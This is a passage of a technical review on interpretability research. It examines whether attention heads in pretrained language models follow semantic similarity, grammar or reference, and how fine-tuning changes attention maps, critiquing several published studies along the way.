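Most of Gemma's heads instead have their largest query and key entries in the slow pairs, which hardly change over short distances. Barbero and colleagues suspect that these pairs carry "semantic" information, which in this line of research means only that the score depends on which tokens are present, not where they are. A head that connects objects with their verbs would count as semantic even though "cat" and "chased" are not close in meaning, so a finding of "semantic attention" does not by itself show that a head attends to similar words.

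Duplicate-token heads create a different confound. If similarity is measured with fixed word vectors, a word and its copy have a cosine similarity of 1. A head that only found copies would therefore give a positive $\beta_1$, even if it never connected "dog" with "puppy". The regression needs a separate variable for identical words. Otherwise, a fall in attention to copies after fine-tuning would look like a fall in attention to words with similar meanings.

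An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase. For example, if "Rex chased" appeared earlier and the current token is "Rex", the head attends to "chased". It can do this because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already recorded in the vector at "chased" that the preceding word was "Rex". Again, the two words need not be related in meaning. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) cites earlier research that found induction heads appear during pretraining, at the same time as a marked improvement in the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

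*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, December 2025), a study of BERT, seems at first to support the similarity claim. The researchers computed the dot product of every pair of output vectors that a head produced for 128 tokens. In the last layer, one head gave high values mostly to copies of the same word, such as "airport", across the whole text. Other heads paired different words, such as "war" with "government". In the late layers, high values fell within the same sentence more often than the roughly 33% expected by chance.

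But these similarities compare what two tokens received, so they show how a head groups tokens rather than how much one token attends to the other. If "war" and "government" both attend to the same comma, their outputs will be nearly the same, even if neither attends to the other. This could be happening in the last layer, where Halevi and colleagues found attention concentrated on punctuation between sentences and clauses.

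### Grammar and reference in BERT

The best-known evidence for syntactic heads is the 2019 study by Clark and colleagues, who applied their most-attended-word test to newspaper text with grammatical labels. One head connected nouns with their determiners (words like "the") in 94.3% of cases, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed offset. Another connected prepositions with their objects in 76.3% of cases, compared with 34.6%. The best head for connecting verbs with their subjects did so in only 58.5% of cases, compared with 45.5% for the best fixed offset.

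No single head did well on grammar as a whole. The best one found the right grammatical parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. Another 2019 study of BERT, by Htut and colleagues, partly agrees. According to the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), both studies found heads that attend to objects more than a positional baseline would, but they differ on subjects and some kinds of modifier. The survey also cites reports of heads that track semantic relations, including two that *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) matched with semantic roles, such as who did what.

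For reference, Clark and colleagues used a collection of texts in which annotators had marked the expressions that refer to the same entity. They asked how often the main word of an expression attended most to the main word of one of its antecedents. The best head was the fourth in layer 5. This table compares its accuracy, in percent, with three simple ways of choosing an antecedent:

| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
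|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Hand-written rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT's best head | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The pronoun column matters most here because pronouns have so little meaning of their own. Picking the nearest copy of the same word is right 47% of the time, since a text often repeats "he" for the same person. The head reaches 64%, so it must use more than copies. It might use number and gender, as do the hand-written rules, which score higher than the head. Still, the head picks a correct antecedent for nearly two thirds of pronouns without any fine-tuning, so it tracks reference to a considerable degree.

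With ordinary nouns, the head beats the same-word rule by 18 percentage points. Clark and colleagues suggest that it may do fuzzy matching between synonyms. If so, the head finds antecedents partly through semantic proximity, and the two kinds of attention can't be distinguished for such pairs. Fine-tuning that strengthened the head would then raise attention to similar words and to antecedents together.

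### Newer models, with interventions

BERT is an encoder, and small by current standards. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in three decoders (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B), with BERT-large for comparison. They also tested whether the models depend on the heads the search found.

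They looked at single grammatical links and short chains of links. In "He sat on the chair", one link runs from "sat" to "chair" and another from "chair" to "on", so a chain of two connects "sat" with "on". They scored heads in much the same way as Clark and colleagues and reported the best head in the model for each link or chain. In Llama 3 8B, the best head for chains like "sat" to "on" scored 70%, and the best head for links like "sat" to "chair" scored 31%. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 71% and 41%.

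Distance explains some of this gap. The chains usually span fewer words than the single links. For example, "on" comes directly after "sat", while "chair" comes three words after "sat". When Sashida and colleagues left out neighboring words, the score for chains like "sat" to "on" fell to 49% in Llama and 57% in GPT-2 XL, still well above the score for the single link. But for chains like "book" to "of" in "a book of science", most of which had linked neighboring words, the score fell from 83% to 42% in Llama and from 76% to 37% in GPT-2 XL, below the score for the corresponding single link. Leaving out neighbors also doesn't exclude heads that attend two or three words back, and the study lacks the comparison with the best fixed offset that Clark and colleagues made.

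For the intervention, the researchers took the top 10% of heads for a link or chain and flattened their attention. Each chosen head kept its weight on the first token, so that the attention sink stayed in place, and divided the rest equally among the other available tokens. They then gave the model two tests. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. These are the drops in GPT-2 XL's accuracy, in percentage points:

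| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Best for "sat" to "chair" | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Best for "sat" to "on" | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All of these drops were larger than those from flattening the same number of randomly chosen heads. The other two models mostly followed the same pattern, although Llama's results on LAMBADA were closer to those for random heads.

So pretrained decoders rely on the attention patterns of these heads, but it is less certain that they rely on them for grammar. Flattening the "sat" to "on" heads reduced accuracy about five times as much on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the wider context, as on the grammar test. A head that often attends a few words back could serve many purposes, and flattening it would damage all of them.

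### Two tests closer to meaning

Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, came closer to testing semantic proximity itself. They took pairs such as "raven" and "animal", in which the second noun names a category that includes the first, and put them into sentences like "I like ravens and other animals". For each pair they also made two false sentences, replacing the true category with either a category that doesn't include ravens ("I like ravens and other people") or a word about as similar to "raven" as the true category is ("I like ravens and other crows"). Each set had 3,425 sentences before they dropped those in which BERT's tokenizer split one of the nouns.

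Average attention between the two nouns looked lowest in the true sentences. If similarity alone set the weights, attention would be about the same in the true sentences and the "crows" sentences, and higher in both than in the "people" sentences. Regneri and colleagues think that higher attention may reflect something like surprise at an odd statement. They then trained a simple classifier on the weights between the two nouns in all 144 heads, and it distinguished the true sentences from the "crows" sentences 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (They name the model as BERT-large, but 12 layers of 12 heads is the size of BERT-base.)

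This is good evidence against the idea that attention depends on similarity alone. How much similarity contributes remains open, because the researchers matched the pairs only roughly and didn't relate the attention weights to a measured similarity. Words like "animal" and "bird" are also categories for many different nouns, so the classifier may partly have learned how BERT attends to those particular words, which is easier than what the researchers intended it to learn.

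Rivière and Trott studied attention in phrases where a model needs the adjective to tell what the noun means. "Lamb", for example, means an animal in "the friendly lamb" and a food in "the marinated lamb". They measured how much weight each attention head gave from "lamb" to the adjective in Pythia, a family of decoders whose developers published copies saved at many points in pretraining. To test how well the models distinguished the meanings, they used the distance between a model's vectors for two uses of a word to predict people's ratings of how related the uses are. The distance explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the model with 14 million parameters and 52% for the one with 410 million.

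In the smaller model, one head gave the adjective an average weight of 0.76, but it was largely a previous-token head rather than one that works out meanings. When Rivière and Trott put two words between the adjective and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". A second head in the same layer kept attending to the adjective but failed a different test, in which the word that helped clarify the meaning was a verb or another noun, as in "He swung the bat". A few heads in the 410-million-parameter model passed both tests.

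They also set the query and key matrices of the chosen heads to zero. In the smaller model, the score fell further than when they did the same to other heads in the same layer, by about a fifth of the original score. In the larger model the extra drop was tiny, and it disappeared in the layer that did best at the task, probably because other heads do similar work.

The heads that passed these tests attend to the word that settles what "lamb" means. That word can be close in meaning to the target, as "marinated" perhaps is to "lamb", but it need not be, since "friendly" settles the meaning just as well. Rivière and Trott leave open whether the same heads would also attend to the adjective in "marinated pork", where the noun is unambiguous. If they do, they may be tracking modifiers in general.

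### How these patterns arise in pretraining

The mathematics of training gives a reason to expect attention to useful words. Saponati and colleagues show that training changes the combined query-key matrix $W$ by a sum of simple terms, one for each pair of a predicted token $i$ and a context token $j$:

$$\Delta W \propto \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}\, (x_i \otimes x_j)$$

Here $x_i \otimes x_j$ is the matrix whose entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is entry $r$ of $x_i$ times entry $c$ of $x_j$.

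The number $\beta_{ij}$ depends on how token $j$ affects the error in predicting token $i$, and has nothing to do with the regression coefficients. If more attention to $j$ would reduce the error, the update raises the score from $i$ to $j$. For any other two tokens $a$ and $b$, the same term changes the score by

$$\beta_{ij}\,(x_a \cdot x_i)(x_j \cdot x_b)$$

The similarities that matter in this formula are between $a$ and $i$ and between $b$ and $j$. After an example in which attention from "lamb" to "marinated" improves prediction, a word like "pork" will also attend more to a word like "roasted". This holds whether or not "lamb" and "marinated" are similar to each other. The formula favors attention between similar words only where they help with prediction, as they do when a text stays on one subject.

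In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from scratch three times and repeatedly measured how well its attention heads matched grammatical links. In every run, the match rose steeply during a sharp drop in the model's prediction error that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. Accuracy on the BLiMP grammar benchmark began to rise rapidly only afterwards. The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the model from different points in training, and the results improved abruptly when these syntactic heads formed. In this case, attention to grammatical structure came before fine-tuning and may have helped it succeed.

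To test whether the heads matter, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the normal model scored 74% on BLiMP, where chance is 50%. The penalized model scored 67% and had a higher prediction error (2.02 compared with 1.77). This is stronger evidence than switching heads off in a finished model, because the penalized model could have learned another method during training but still did worse.

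However, more attention to grammar did not always help. The model rewarded for attending to grammar scored no higher on BLiMP than the normally trained model, and its prediction error of 2.39 was by far the highest. Penalizing that attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave slightly better predictions than normal training, though this advantage faded with longer training. The researchers conclude that attention to grammar competes with other useful strategies.

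*A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of sudden switch, from position to meaning. The model has one layer and one head, and each input "sentence" is just two random vectors, which makes it simple enough to analyze exactly. It learns to imitate a target that mixes the two vectors partly by their content and partly by their order. When the ratio of training examples to vector length passes a threshold, the solution with the lowest training error switches from attending by position to attending by content. The more the target depends on position, the more data this switch requires.

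This result is about which solution is best for a given amount of data, not a change over time within one training run. In the experiments, ordinary training reached the predicted solutions when it started near them, but from random starts it could reach either one or get stuck in a different solution.

The model's notion of meaning is also narrow. Cui and colleagues use a single learned vector $q$ for both queries and keys, so apart from position and scaling, the score of two tokens is

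$$s_{ij} \propto (x_i \cdot q)(x_j \cdot q)$$

The attention score is high when both tokens point the same way along $q$. This is similarity in one respect, but only because the model uses the same vector twice, which real heads don't do. Nothing in the model corresponds to reference or cause. To the extent that the result carries over to language models, it concerns training from scratch, and attention switches toward meaning rather than away from it.

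### How much of the starting point holds

Some pretrained heads appear to favor similar words, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that attention *mainly* follows semantic proximity. BERT's best reference head may match synonyms, and in O'Desky's analysis, more heads leaned toward similar vectors than away from them. However, a large part of all attention in BERT and GPT-2 goes to separators or the first token, and many of the heads that researchers understand best follow position, repeated words or grammar.

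No one has yet measured, across all the heads of one pretrained model, how much of the attention is explained by semantic similarity once distance and repeated words are accounted for. Without that measurement, there is no firm baseline for judging a fall in attention to similar words after fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, at least one attention head in BERT already picked the correct antecedent most of the time. Fine-tuning could therefore strengthen attention to referential dependencies but wouldn't have to create it, so it is wrong to contrast semantic proximity before fine-tuning with reference after it. None of these studies labeled causal links between words, so they don't show how closely a pretrained model's attention follows those links.

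## Before-and-after comparisons of attention maps

If fine-tuning moves attention from similar words to antecedents and causes, a model's attention maps for the same text should differ before and after fine-tuning. Researchers have compared these maps since 2019, at first in BERT and more recently in small decoders. Fine-tuning changes the maps, and in BERT the last layers usually change most. But most of these comparisons measure only how much a map changed or which kinds of words gained attention, so they can't show whether attention moved to an antecedent or a cause.

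### BERT before and after seven tasks

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on seven tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. In one task, SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. In the other six, it compares two pieces of text, for example to decide whether they mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP) or whether one follows from the other (RTE and MNLI). The researchers left out the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, because its dataset was too small. None of the seven tasks trains the model specifically to resolve pronouns, so they are a weak test of whether fine-tuning shifts attention toward referential dependencies.

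Kovaleva and colleagues compared the attention maps of each of BERT's 144 heads before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity averaged over up to 1,000 examples per task. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP. Fine-tuning also raised task scores by an average of 35.9 points, and the researchers concluded that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind this gain.

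The gain does not necessarily come from attention, though. Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 49.1% on SST-2, which has two possible answers, and 31.7% on MNLI, which has three. Both scores are close to chance, as expected if the output layer is still untrained for the task. Training that layer alone might account for much of the improvement.

They then measured how much attention each head gave to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, negation words and BERT's special tokens. For each word, they added up the weight it received from all the tokens in the text and divided the sum by the text's length. After fine-tuning on MRPC, RTE and QQP, some heads gave more attention to nouns and direct objects, and after QNLI (a task about questions and their answers) some gave more to negation words. They reported no such rise for pronouns. All of these weights were negligible compared with those on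 the special tokens.

That comparison is demanding, because the weight on a noun can double from 0.02 to 0.04 and still be far below the 0.60 on a separator in the same row. The researchers don't give the size of the increases, so some could be large in relative terms. But this measure adds up attention from every token, so it wouldn't detect that a pronoun had begun to attend to its antecedent if other words attended to that antecedent less.

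The researchers searched for heads that connect pronouns with nouns, or verbs with their subjects. The candidates they found attend to neighboring tokens. Related words are often next to each other in English, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these heads track the links between words or only their positions. Clark and colleagues found a head in BERT that tracks reference, so the failure here probably has more to do with the method than with the model.

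In the last layer of the fine-tuned BERT models, the [CLS] token attended most to the separator on four tasks and to punctuation on the other three. The classifier reads its answer from [CLS], so one might have expected that token's attention to show which features the model had learned to use.

### Roles and repeated words

Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for semantic roles, such as who feels an emotion or who buys something. They took 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that labels these roles, and kept only those in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart. For each sentence, they recorded the largest attention weight that each head of the pretrained model gave to a linked pair. Two heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both gave a high weight to "he" when processing "agitated".

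The researchers point out that these values are above the 99th percentile for all heads. But with 144 heads, the top one or two will be above it whatever the heads do, and the researchers didn't compare these values with those for pairs of words that have no such link. So it isn't certain that these heads track roles.

They then switched off each head in the fine-tuned models by making it give every token the same weight. Switching off either of the two role heads didn't lower accuracy on any of the tasks, and they concluded that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this kind of semantic information. But other heads might have compensated, and the tasks may not require information about roles. The scores are also noisy. On RTE, switching off the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points, but that is only about nine of the 278 validation examples that Mosbach and colleagues count.

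One result from this experiment goes against the claim. The models fine-tuned on RTE and on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, both depended on the same two heads. On random examples, the maps of these heads showed high weights between words that appear in both sentences, so the models relied on semantic proximity in its most literal form.

Matching words is a useful shortcut for these tasks because two sentences with many words in common are likely to be similar in meaning, and one is more likely to follow from the other. If fine-tuning rewards whatever helps with the task, it may well strengthen attention to similar words in one task and weaken it in another.

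### Grammatical links after fine-tuning

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, measured specific links between words before and after fine-tuning. They used BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and fine-tuned one copy on CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical, and another on MNLI. For each type of grammatical link, they checked how often a word's most-attended word was the one it is linked to, ignoring the direction of the link, and reported the best head in each model. The table gives some of their results in percent, next to a rule that always picks the most common position for that type of link:

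| Link | Example | Position rule | Pretrained | After CoLA | After MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | "chased", "cat" | 40.5 | 86.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Verb and subject | "dog", "barked" | 40.4 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| Clause and its marker | "because", "rained" | 53.7 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Main verb and adverbial clause | "stayed", "rained" | 10.2 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Verb and clause as subject | "matters", "won" | 25.9 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 63.0 |

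Most scores barely changed, and Htut and colleagues concluded that neither task substantially altered the overall pattern. In the last two rows, however, the model trained on MNLI did clearly better. Htut and colleagues suggest that training on a task about meaning encourages links over longer distances and slightly weakens shorter ones.

The adverbial clause is the closest to a causal dependency in these comparisons. In "We stayed home because it rained", it links the cause, "rained", to the effect, "stayed". The rise from 26.6% to 34.5% therefore gives some support to the claim that fine-tuning strengthens attention along causal links. But adverbial clauses also express times, conditions and purposes, as in "when it rained" or "if it rained", and the researchers didn't separate these uses. The link between "because" and its own clause became slightly weaker. The results come from one fine-tuned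 copy per task, and the researchers chose the best of 384 heads on the same sentences they used to score it.

The larger rise, for clauses that serve as subjects (such as "that she won" in "That she won matters"), is weaker evidence than it looks. Every model's score for this link is a multiple of 1/27, so the test sentences probably contained only 27 cases. If so, the rise from 48.1% to 63.0% means the best head got 17 right instead of 13. Another pretrained version of BERT-large, which distinguishes capital letters, got 15 right without fine-tuning.

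### Maps, matrices and the term "attention weights"

A later study seems to show that attention is much steadier than the rest of the model. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared 25 copies of BERT trained in the same way from different random starting points. They trained a network to translate the internal vectors of one copy into those of another and measured the error. For the vectors, the error was about 0.02 in the first six layers and rose to more than 0.06 in the last. After fine-tuning, it reached 0.12. For what they call attention weights, it stayed between about 0.0002 and 0.0004 in nearly all cases, before and after fine-tuning.

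Ren and colleagues use "attention weights" to mean the weight matrices in the attention layers, which are parameters of the model and, unlike attention maps, don't depend on the text, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning leaves attention maps unchanged. They also compared different copies with each other rather than comparing each copy with its own earlier state, so the distances would have stayed the same if fine-tuning had changed all 25 copies in the same way. Raw distances also depend on the size of the numbers involved, which makes distances between matrices hard to compare with distances between vectors.

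Similar matrices aren't even necessary for similar maps. The scores depend only on the product $W_Q W_K^{T}$. If $R$ is any invertible matrix of the right size, a head with the matrices $W_Q R$ and $W_K (R^{-1})^{T}$ computes exactly the same scores, because

$$(W_Q R)\,\big(W_K (R^{-1})^{T}\big)^{T} = W_Q R R^{-1} W_K^{T} = W_Q W_K^{T}$$

Two heads can therefore have very different query and key matrices and identical maps.

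In the thesis *DeformAr*, Younes fine-tuned an Arabic and an English BERT to label the names of people, places and organizations. He set up two separate before-and-after comparisons for each head, one of its attention maps, which he calls "attention scores", and one of its query, key and value matrices, which he calls "attention weights".

Using both comparisons could help locate a change. If a head's map has changed a lot but its matrices have hardly changed, most of the change probably comes from earlier layers. Comparing the matrices is only a rough guide, because it includes the value matrix, which does not affect the head's own map, and because even a small change in the query and key matrices can matter if it affects directions that are common in the text. Neither comparison takes account of what the words mean or refer to.

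### Why the last layers tend to change most

Changes in BERT's earlier layers carry through to the attention maps of later layers, which may explain at least part of a large change there after fine-tuning. Such a change might still suggest that fine-tuning affects how the model handles meaning and reference, since later layers are further from the raw words.

This can be written as a sum. Let $x$ and $W$ be a head's input vectors and combined query-key matrix before fine-tuning, and $x'$ and $W'$ the same things afterwards. The change in the score from token $i$ to token $j$ is

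$$s'_{ij} - s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big[\,x_i (W' - W)\, x_j^{T} \;+\; \big(x'_i W' x_j'^{T} - x_i W' x_j^{T}\big)\Big]$$

The first part comes from changes to the head's own matrices and the second from changes to its input. In the first layer, the second part is zero unless fine-tuning has altered the initial token vectors. In layer 12, the second part includes the effects of changes in all eleven earlier layers.

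Suppose, as a very rough model, that fine-tuning changes every layer by the same amount and that the resulting disturbances are independent and add up. The disturbance to a layer's input then grows with the square root of the number of earlier layers, so it is about 3.3 times as large in layer 12 as in layer 2. Attention maps in the last layers would change most even though fine-tuning had changed every layer equally.

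Even if training changed every layer's matrices equally, changes in earlier layers would still affect the attention maps of later layers. Running the fine-tuned head on the original model's vectors could separate this effect from that of changes in the head's own matrices. The cosine comparison in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* combines the two.

However, inherited change can't be the whole explanation. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA in two ways. In the usual setup, the classifier reads only the vector of the first token, which works like BERT's [CLS]. In the alternative, it reads the average of all token vectors. They then measured the attention from the first token to every token in each layer, using sentences from a separate word-order test.

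When the classifier used the first token, the entropy of that token's attention rose sharply in the last three layers, and the earth mover's distance from the original model's attention was largest in layers 11 and 12. When the classifier used the average over tokens, both changes were small, and the entropy fell slightly in the last layer.

The same task and training data affected this row quite differently depending on where the classifier reads its input. Mosbach and colleagues explain that when the classifier reads only the first token, that token must gather information from the whole sentence, so it spreads its attention over more tokens. This has no particular connection to reference or cause. A similar need could explain some of the late change in the other BERT studies, where the classifier also reads a single token. However, the experiment covers only one model, one task and one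 row of each map, and the other rows may have changed differently.

They also found signs that fine-tuning alters the last layers themselves. After fine-tuning on CoLA or SST-2, both BERT and RoBERTa became worse at predicting missing words, the task they were originally trained on. The researchers then replaced fine-tuned layers with the original ones, starting from the last, and traced most of the damage to the last layers. Restoring those layers wouldn't have helped much if the damage came mainly from changes in earlier layers. Because the test replaces whole layers, it doesn't separate the effects of changes in attention from those of changes in the feedforward networks.

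Ren and colleagues found that the vectors of different BERT copies diverge more in the later layers even before fine-tuning. Although that result concerns vectors rather than attention maps, it is another reason not to take a large change in the last layers as a sign of new linguistic knowledge.

### Summarizing news

Summarization may test the claim better than classifying single sentences, since a news article mentions the same people many times and often explains why things happened. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on news articles and their summaries. The model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with human summaries on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.137 to 0.186.

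The entropy of attention fell in 62% of GPT-2's heads, or about 89 of 144. Mishra interprets this as a shift toward "focused information selection". But as in the earlier example with Rex and the cat, entropy can also fall because the attention sink gets stronger. This could have happened in many of the heads without any of them getting better at selecting information. Fine-tuning also has no uniform effect on how focused attention is. Entropy didn't fall in the other 38% of heads, and in RoBERTa on CoLA, the first token's attention became more spread out.

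The study is unclear about which layers changed most. Mishra names layers 2, 3 and 5 in one place and layers 5 to 8 in another. The numbers also conflict. Mishra measures change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the two heads that changed most had values of 0.85 and 0.78. Because the divergence is never negative, a layer of twelve heads that includes the one with 0.85 must have an average of at least 0.07, but the highest value given for any layer is 0.024. The two sets of figures must come from different calculations. Neither list of layers matches the pattern in BERT, where the last two layers changed most.

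Mishra calls layers 2, 3 and 5 a "summarization circuit" and tested the idea by applying LoRA only to them. This gave a ROUGE-1 score of 0.182, compared with 0.148 for ordinary LoRA. However, the targeted version also had its own learning rate and a smaller batch size, so the improvement may have come from the training settings. The study also didn't compare it with LoRA on three other layers. Mishra acknowledges that the study doesn't include causal tracing, which would test whether these components actually produce the summaries.

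The most specific change observed was in one head in layer 5, which came to attend to sentences at the beginning of paragraphs. This is useful for summarizing news, where important information tends to come early, but the pattern is based on position in the document rather than on reference or cause.

### Learning from readers' eye movements

In *The Role of Eye-Tracking Data in Encoder-Based Models*, Domenichelli, Dini and colleagues looked more closely at which words gain attention. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, to predict how long and how often people look at each word. They trained a separate model for each reader, using data from 9 people reading Italian and 25 reading English. They then measured how much attention each kind of word received in about 25,000 other sentences with grammatical labels. They excluded the start- and end-of-sentence tokens, which are likely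 attention sinks, and rescaled the remaining attention to add up to 1.

In both languages, punctuation received less attention after training on eye movements. Prepositions, determiners and auxiliary verbs received more. Words close to their grammatical head (the word they depend on, as "the" depends on "cat" in "the cat") also received more on average, especially when the head came later. Domenichelli and colleagues conclude that this training shifts attention toward syntactic cues.

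Several of these results may be the same result in different forms. The attention shares add up to 1, so when punctuation loses attention, other words gain it. Determiners, prepositions and auxiliaries usually come just before their heads, as in "the cat", "in Rome" or "has left". If these words gain attention for any reason, words close to a following head will gain it too.

More importantly, the researchers measured the attention a word receives from the whole sentence, not the attention between the word and its grammatical head. If "the" receives more attention in "the old cat", the extra attention could come from any word in the sentence. The result doesn't show that the model has become better at following grammatical links, let alone that it follows referential ones.

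The researchers were surprised that function words gained attention, since this doesn't fit what is known about how people read. Their method of comparing attention with reading times may help explain it. They found that the correlation between the two became stronger after fine-tuning, especially in the deeper layers, but they used its absolute value, so a model that gave most attention to the words people read fastest would also score highly. If readers pass quickly over short function words, more attention to those words could strengthen the correlation while making the model's attention less like a human reader's.

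This is still one of the few findings of attention shifting toward or away from particular words. Function words have little meaning of their own, so semantic proximity can't easily explain attention to them. But models are rarely fine-tuned to predict reading times, and one that is may change in ways that a chatbot or a question-answering system doesn't.

### Noun phrases in five small models

The stated conclusion of *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models* (Jeon and Strube, 2025) comes closest to the claim. The paper reports that fine-tuning five small chat models with LoRA improved them by increasing their attention to entities, the people and things that a text is about, but its own results table shows attention to entities decreasing in most of the models. An increase would have been fairly direct evidence that fine-tuning strengthens attention to the words that matter for reference.

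The task was SST-5, in which a model rates the opinion in a film review on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. LoRA trained additions to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layers, so it could change the maps directly. Jeon and Strube used a parser to find noun phrases of up to four words and counted every token in them as an entity token. They averaged the last layer's attention maps over all heads and divided the total attention between different tokens into three shares: among entity tokens, between entity tokens and other tokens, and among other tokens.

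The table gives each model's accuracy and the change in each share, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Entity–entity | Entity–other | Other–other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.38 | 0.60 | −0.91 | +0.95 | +0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 | 0.52 | −0.94 | +0.52 | +3.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.52 | −0.62 | −0.27 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.49 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
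| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.42 | 0.61 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.16 |

Jeon and Strube write that attention between entity tokens increased in all five models and attention between other tokens decreased. In their table, attention between entity tokens fell in four of the five, by 0.49 to 0.94 points, and attention between other tokens rose in the same four. Only Phi-3.5 matches the text, with a rise of 0.04 points. Perhaps they subtracted the values in the wrong order, but reversing the signs would make the other four models match the text and Phi-3.5 contradict it.

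The claim is still unsupported if it is read more generously, to cover all attention that involves an entity token. The sum of the first two shares changes by +0.04, −0.42, −0.89, −0.09 and +0.02 points.

The error appears in the workshop's published proceedings, which contain both the statement and the table. The abstract in the official record of Jeon and Strube's paper repeats the conclusion. The paper's page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research in this field, listed no correction in February 2026.

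The table is also inconsistent with Jeon and Strube's definitions, under which the three shares cover all attention between different tokens. The shares should therefore add up to 100% and their changes to zero, but for Llama 3.2 1B the changes add up to +2.80 points, about three times as large as the fall in entity–entity attention. One possible reason is that the formula for mixed pairs counts attention from entity tokens to other tokens but not the reverse. Changes of less than one point are hard to interpret when the totals are off by this much.

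### Accuracy without a shift to entities

Even if the figures are roughly right, they don't show a link between higher accuracy and attention to entities. Accuracy rose by 19 points in Phi-3.5, whose attention shares moved by at most 0.16 points. It rose by 26 points in Llama 3.2 1B, where attention between entity tokens fell the most.

Much of the improvement may instead come from Gemma learning to use the whole rating scale, which doesn't require any change in which words it attends to. For their error analysis, Jeon and Strube tested the models on 1,000 reviews, 200 for each of the five ratings. Before fine-tuning, Gemma never answered "very negative" or "very positive", so it couldn't have scored above 60%. Afterwards, it gave these answers 244 and 188 times.

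The attention sink at the special token that marks the beginning of a text could explain part of the pattern in the table. The method as described does not exclude this token, and if it was included, it counted as one of the other tokens. Fine-tuning that strengthened the sink would then raise the entity–other and other–other shares and lower the entity–entity share, as happened in Gemma, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen. Averaging over all the heads could also have hidden a change in a few that track entities.

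Even a real increase in entity–entity attention would not have been evidence about reference, because Jeon and Strube didn't label pairs of expressions for the same entity, such as "the director" and "she". In "The director loves the old theater", attention from "theater" to "old" counts as attention between entity tokens because both words are in the same noun phrase. Attention from "theater" to "director" also counts, although these are different entities. If the parser finds a name that the tokenizer splits into three pieces, attention among those pieces counts too. Jeon and Strube call their use of noun phrases a simplification and treat attention as a correlate of the model's behavior, not as its cause.

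The choice of task makes a shift toward reference even less likely, because a model rating the reviews in SST-5 rarely has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The reviews are mostly single sentences, averaging about 23 tokens. To rate "a dull film with a wonderful cast", a model has to weigh "dull" against "wonderful".

### Separating the effect of the task from the effect of training

Comparing a model with one fine-tuned copy can't separate the effects of learning the task from other effects of training. Some of the change depends on chance, such as the order of the training examples. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that differed only in the random choices made in fine-tuning gave different answers on about 8% of MNLI examples. The attention maps of such models presumably differ as well. With only one fine-tuned copy per task, researchers can't tell how much of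 a change in attention would recur in a second copy.

Training on eye movements is a partial exception, because the researchers averaged over many models, each trained on data from a different reader. That makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall shift. But all the models learned the same kind of task, so it is still unclear whether the shift came from reading behavior in particular or would have followed any further training on short texts.

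These studies also provide almost no evidence about whether fine-tuning weakens attention to similar words, because none of them compares attention weights with a measure of similarity. The closest evidence comes from the two BERT heads that matched repeated words, and in those heads the fine-tuned models relied on similarity.

None of the studies includes a second copy of the model fine-tuned on a control task for reference or cause. Mosbach and colleagues came closest when they changed only where the classifier reads its input. This let them identify a cause of the late-layer change that they would have missed with a single before-and-after comparison.

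## Controlled experiments on negation and syntax

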